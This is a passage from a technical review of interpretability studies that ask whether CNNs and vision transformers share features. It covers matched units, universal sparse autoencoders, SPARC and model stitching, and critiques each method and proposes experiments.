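Several units often respond to the same thing, so the team grouped them into concepts, typically about 50 per dataset. For images of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish, the person's head and hand, skin tone, shading and outlines.

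Fifty is a small number for networks with tens of thousands of units, but a concept counted only if it had its own unit in every network, including the generator. The method therefore misses any feature that even one network spreads over several units.

Matched units can also be less similar than the matching suggests. The procedure matches the ResNet unit and the ViT unit to the same generator unit but doesn't compare them with each other. If both have a correlation of 0.6 with the generator unit, their correlation with each other could in principle be as low as 0.6² − (1 − 0.6²) = −0.28. The procedure also sets no minimum correlation, since it only requires two units to be among each other's closest matches. Some matches reflect context. On one photograph of a dog with its mouth closed, the matched "tongue" units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO's ResNet were both active where the tongue would normally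 be.

The team also used the matched units to edit images. They lowered the target values for one or two of the generator's activation maps, then searched for a latent code that produced the new values. This emptied a glass of beer, reduced the water in a fountain and removed the food from a plate. Raising the values added a tongue to a dog. Shifting all the matched maps sideways shifted the whole image.

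These edits show that the units are closely tied to what the generator draws, but they are weaker evidence than ablations because a new latent code changes many other units too. The team edited the latent code because overwriting the units directly produced visual artefacts. The edits also change only the generator, and nobody altered the matching unit in a ResNet or a ViT to see whether the network stopped recognising beer.

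Another experiment did pass information from one network to another. The team ran a photograph through a recognition network and searched for a latent code that gave the generator's matched units the same activation maps. Given photographs of dogs, a generator trained on cats produced cats in the dogs' poses. Adding the matches to an ordinary method for reconstructing photographs raised its average score on 5,000 ImageNet images from 14.0 to 15.4 decibels, or about 28% less squared error. Matches with CLIP's ResNet alone reached 15.2, so most of the gain did not require a ViT.

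### What happens as the networks grow

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted shared neurons in models of different sizes. They used 50,000 generated images to match neurons in image generators with neurons in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio vision encoders, which had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. This time, they counted two neurons as shared only if each was the other's closest match.

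The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons $x$,

$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the network falls to 40% of what it was. Language models with up to 30 billion parameters showed a similar trend. Untrained networks had very few matches and no consistent trend, so the matching procedure alone does not explain the result.

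In larger models, the shared neurons also became more selective, while the rest remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition. In their account, the features that matter most for the task get their own neurons, which makes them easy to match across networks, and each network mixes the remaining features in its own way. Cammarata would presumably dispute the claim about the remaining features.

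All the models in this study are transformers. If the trend also holds between families, a smaller share of a billion-parameter ViT's neurons than of a small ViT's would have counterparts in a ResNet-50, even if attention made no difference. A comparison between the families should therefore use networks of similar size.

### One dictionary for several networks

Sparse autoencoders can find shared features that no single neuron represents. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three networks at once. Each network has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a list of feature strengths, and its own decoder, which turns such a list back into activations. At every training step, the team picked one network $i$ at random, encoded its activations as $Z$ and used $Z$ to predict the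 activations of all three,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \big\rVert,$$

where $D^{(j)}$ is the decoder of network $j$. The training therefore favours features that help to predict the other networks.

None of the three was a CNN. They were DINOv2, SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels.

To measure how evenly the networks share a feature, the team computed what fraction $p_i$ of its activations occurred in each network, and then the entropy

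$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i.$$

A feature active on 100 patches in each of the three networks scores 1. One active on 150 patches in each of two networks and none in the third scores log 2/log 3, or 0.63. More than 1,000 features, about a sixth of the dictionary, had the maximum score. Another group scored around 0.6, which suggests that two of the networks share them.

A feature can be equally common in all three networks and still be active on different patches in each. On average, only 27% to 34% of a feature's activations in one network coincided with activations in both of the others. For the hundred or so most important features, the figure was above 50%. Thasarathan and colleagues report that the features most often active in all three networks at once tend to be the most important for reconstruction (correlation 0.63). Part of this correlation arises because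 a feature that is active more often has more chances to coincide and also contributes more to the reconstruction.

Shared training may also create some of the shared features. When the team trained a separate SAE on each network, only 23% of the universal features had a close match in SigLIP's SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the ViT's. The unmatched features could be real ones that the separate SAEs missed, or combinations that are useful mainly for predicting one network from another. Training two separate SAEs on the same network would give a baseline, since even those would not match perfectly.

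One universal feature responds to curves in all three networks, though DINOv2 responds more strongly to large curves than the other two. DINOv2 also has its own features for converging lines and tilted views, and SigLIP has its own for text. All three networks are ViTs, so these differences probably come from how they were trained.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the networks to share features. Its main model combines DINOv2 with CLIP's image and text encoders. For each image and its caption, SPARC adds up the three networks' scores for each of 8,192 features and makes only the 64 features with the highest totals available to the networks. Suppose one feature scores 9 in CLIP's image encoder, 1 in the text encoder and 0.5 in DINOv2, for a total of 10.5, and another scores 3 in each, for a total of 9. If there were room for only one, SPARC would select the first and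 count it as active in DINOv2, even though DINOv2 hardly has it.

The researchers also trained versions without this shared selection, and versions without the loss term that trains each network's features to predict the other networks' activations. To compare a feature's meaning across networks, they took the 50 images that activate it most in each network and measured how much the images' labels overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1.

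| Training method | Features active in all three networks | Overlap of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shared selection and cross-prediction | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| Shared selection only | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Cross-prediction only | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Neither | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 45.3% | 0.22 |

Without either constraint, nothing ties feature 279 in one network to feature 279 in another, so 0.17 is roughly the overlap expected by chance. Yet 86% of those features were active in all three networks, which makes the percentage of features active everywhere nearly useless as a measure of shared meaning. The universal SAE scored only slightly above 0.17, but this was the SPARC team's own run, on different data and with a text encoder as one of the three networks.

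SPARC's 0.80 is hard to interpret as evidence about the networks themselves, because SPARC selects features for all three jointly. A feature can be active only on images where this selection chose it, so the top images for all three networks come from the same pool. SPARC could also predict 56% of the variation in DINOv2's activations from CLIP's image features, compared with 69% from DINOv2's own. This is better evidence that the two networks share information, but DINOv2's scores had already helped to choose the features. A larger version with ten encoders added Swin and several language models but, like the first, included no CNN.

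### The claim of a unified learning mechanism

In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim, that CNNs and ViTs learn in the same way. They argue that each unit picks out a few small groups of classes, and that these groups stand out more clearly from noise in later layers.

Their transformer has seven layers and uses a convolution instead of cutting the image into patches. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. To study one layer, they cut the network after it, trained a new classifier on the layer's output, and then set all of the classifier's weights to zero except those from one unit. For images of each class $i$, they recorded the average score of every class $j$. They divided this 100-by-100 table by its largest entry, kept entries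 above 0.3, and rearranged the classes into clusters.

This removes units from the new classifier and leaves the network itself intact. Apart from any constant that the classifier adds, the table is also simpler than it looks, because with a single unit connected, each entry is

$$M_{ij} = \bar a_i\, w_j,$$

the unit's average value for class $i$ times its weight for class $j$. Suppose a unit averages 4 on roses, 3 on tulips and 0.5 on trucks, and its weights for these classes are 2, 1.5 and −1. The entries for roses and tulips are 8, 6, 6 and 4.5, while the largest entry for photographs of trucks is 1. After division by 8, only roses and tulips exceed 0.3, and they form a cluster of two.

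The method therefore combines a unit's class selectivity with how a new classifier uses it. Any network that separates the classes well should produce clusters of some kind, whatever steps it uses. The signal-to-noise measure rose from 1.74 after the first layer to 3.28 after the last, but more than half of that increase came in the last layer. The paper contains no new CNN experiments and relies on the group's earlier work on single filters.

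The pruning results are more informative. In vision transformers, Koresh and colleagues kept only the classifier weights that connect each unit with the classes in its clusters. Removing at least 80% of the weights left accuracy at about 81%. When they removed about 94% and retrained briefly, accuracy was about 77%, compared with 53% after they removed the same number at random. The group had already pruned CNN classifiers on the same principle. So one method for finding dispensable weights works in both families, though the evidence concerns the classifier much more than the convolutions or attention that feed it.

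The four heads in the last layer also specialised in different classes. For 74 of the 100 classes, one head's units had at least twice as many matching cluster entries as any other head's. Ordinary convolutional layers have no heads, so the two families can't share this specialisation.

### Do matching units have matching effects?

None of these studies deleted a unit in a CNN and its match in a ViT. The closest evidence comes from teams that ran the same intervention on both families without matching individual units. Melander and colleagues could impair one class more than others by deleting selected groups of units in ResNet-50 and in ViT-B, but the effect was weaker in ViT-B. Wang and Lu found that a CNN and a ViT stop depending on a cue's original location at similar relative depths. Quite different parts in the two families could produce these similar patterns of damage.

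The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. A researcher could take a matched pair from *Rosetta Neurons*, delete the channel from the ResNet and record the change in accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then do the same for the ViT neuron. If the two units have the same function, their lists of changes should correlate better than the lists for unmatched pairs. A poor correlation would be harder to interpret, since other ViT neurons may encode the same concept and keep accuracy from falling. Deleting whole groups of matched units would reduce that problem.

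### Joining half of one network to half of another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use what another has computed. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015. Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023), in *Stitchable Neural Networks*, write the joined network as

$$F(x) = T_m\big(S(H_l(x))\big),$$

where $H_l$ is the first network up to layer $l$, $T_m$ is the second network after layer $m$, and $S$ is a small stitching layer between them. In the standard test, researchers keep both networks fixed and train only $S$. If the joined network is about as accurate as the second one, the two halves are compatible.

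ResNet-50's third stage produces a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 channels, and ViT-B/16 has a matching 14 by 14 grid of patch tokens with 768 numbers each. A stitch from the ResNet to the ViT could therefore use one 1,024 by 768 weight matrix, applied at every position. But the ViT also needs a class token, and the ResNet has nothing that corresponds to it.

Pan and colleagues cite two earlier studies as showing that CNNs and ViTs can be stitched together with little loss of accuracy. One of them, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) by Yamini Bansal and colleagues, seems to be weaker support than the citation suggests. Its appendix describes stitches between convolutional networks and, for ViTs, a 768 by 768 stitch, which would fit two ViTs of the same width but not a ResNet-50 and a ViT.

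*ReStNet* (2025) directly stitches a CNN to a transformer, joining the lower part of a ResNet-18 to the upper part of Swin-T. The combined network reached 99.72% on ImageNette, compared with 99.49% for Swin-T alone, with apparently only 0.03 million trained parameters. This was an easy case, because ImageNette has just ten classes, chosen to be easy to tell apart, and because Swin-T, like a ResNet, has a shrinking grid and no class token. The combined network also has 26.7 million parameters, more than twice as many as a whole ResNet-18, so most of it must come from the transformer.

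Successful stitching may also be weaker evidence of shared mechanisms than it seems. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched models trained on other tasks and other kinds of data into image classifiers. Even clustered random noise worked, probably because the stitching layer learns from the class labels. If the noise comes in ten clusters, one for each class, the layer can map each cluster to activations that the second network treats as that class. The joined network then gives the right answers without any information about what the objects look like.

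*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes this failure to invariances, the changes to an image that leave a network's representation the same. Ordinary stitching does not account for them. A CNN that relies on fur and a ViT that relies on outlines could be stitched successfully on ordinary cat photographs, because fur and outline both indicate a cat. Testing the joined network on a cat's outline filled with elephant skin would show whether it relies on texture or outline.

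*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes another control, stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the stitching layer learns by itself. It also shows that similarity measures related to CKA can put an upper limit on the stitching error. But a low similarity score does not imply that stitching will fail. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which common similarity scores did not track stitched accuracy at all, and *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites tests in which such scores did not detect changes that strongly affected performance.

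The most recent work compares only transformers. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joins pairs of large encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Simple ways of training the stitch failed, but stitching worked when the researchers trained the joined network to reproduce the second network's final features. This target is harder to meet through a shortcut than a correct label is, because the stitch has to recover a whole vector for each image. The joined networks also outperformed controls that stitched a network to itself, so the extra layer does not explain all of their performance. Applying the same procedure to CLIP's ResNets and ViTs would be a much better test of the two families than using ten easy classes.

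Stitching replaces half a network at once, which is too coarse to identify a shared mechanism. A finer test would replace a single unit. Suppose a ResNet channel matches a ViT neuron, and on some image the channel is two standard deviations above its average at a dog's ear. One could set the ViT neuron to two standard deviations above its own average at the corresponding patch, use the channel to set the neuron's value at every other patch in the same way, and run the rest of the ViT. If this preserved accuracy on dogs but replacing the neuron with its average did not, the ViT could use the ResNet's signal in place of its own. Nobody appears to have tried this across the two families.

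### Could the training data explain the matches?

Four of the five recognition networks and two of the generators in *Rosetta Neurons* were trained on ImageNet, so one could object that the matches reflect the photographs and have little to do with how the networks work. This objection has some merit, but it combines two different ones.

Matched units may not represent the same feature. One unit could detect tongues and the other the part of a dog's face where tongues usually appear. This is a serious problem for all the evidence from activations. More photographs of the same kind would have the same problem, so researchers need images that separate correlated properties, such as dogs with closed mouths, or artificial curves like those that Cammarata and colleagues drew for InceptionV1.

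The other objection is that both networks have the same feature, but only because the data made it useful. That could be true even if they share a mechanism. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that different models learn some concepts because those concepts are inherent in the visual world. CLIP's ResNet had matching units even though it was trained on web images instead of ImageNet. Common data can therefore explain why two networks detect ears, but it doesn't show whether they detect them in the same way.

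To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers could train ResNets and ViTs of similar size on two photograph collections with no categories in common, using several random initializations for each. They could then count the matching units between every pair of networks on a third set of images. Pairs of ResNets trained on the same data would show how many matches to expect when the architecture is the same. If a ResNet and a ViT trained on the same data matched almost as often, while two ResNets trained on different data matched much less, the features would depend mainly on the data. Researchers would still have to trace how each network produces a matched feature to find out whether the two share a mechanism.
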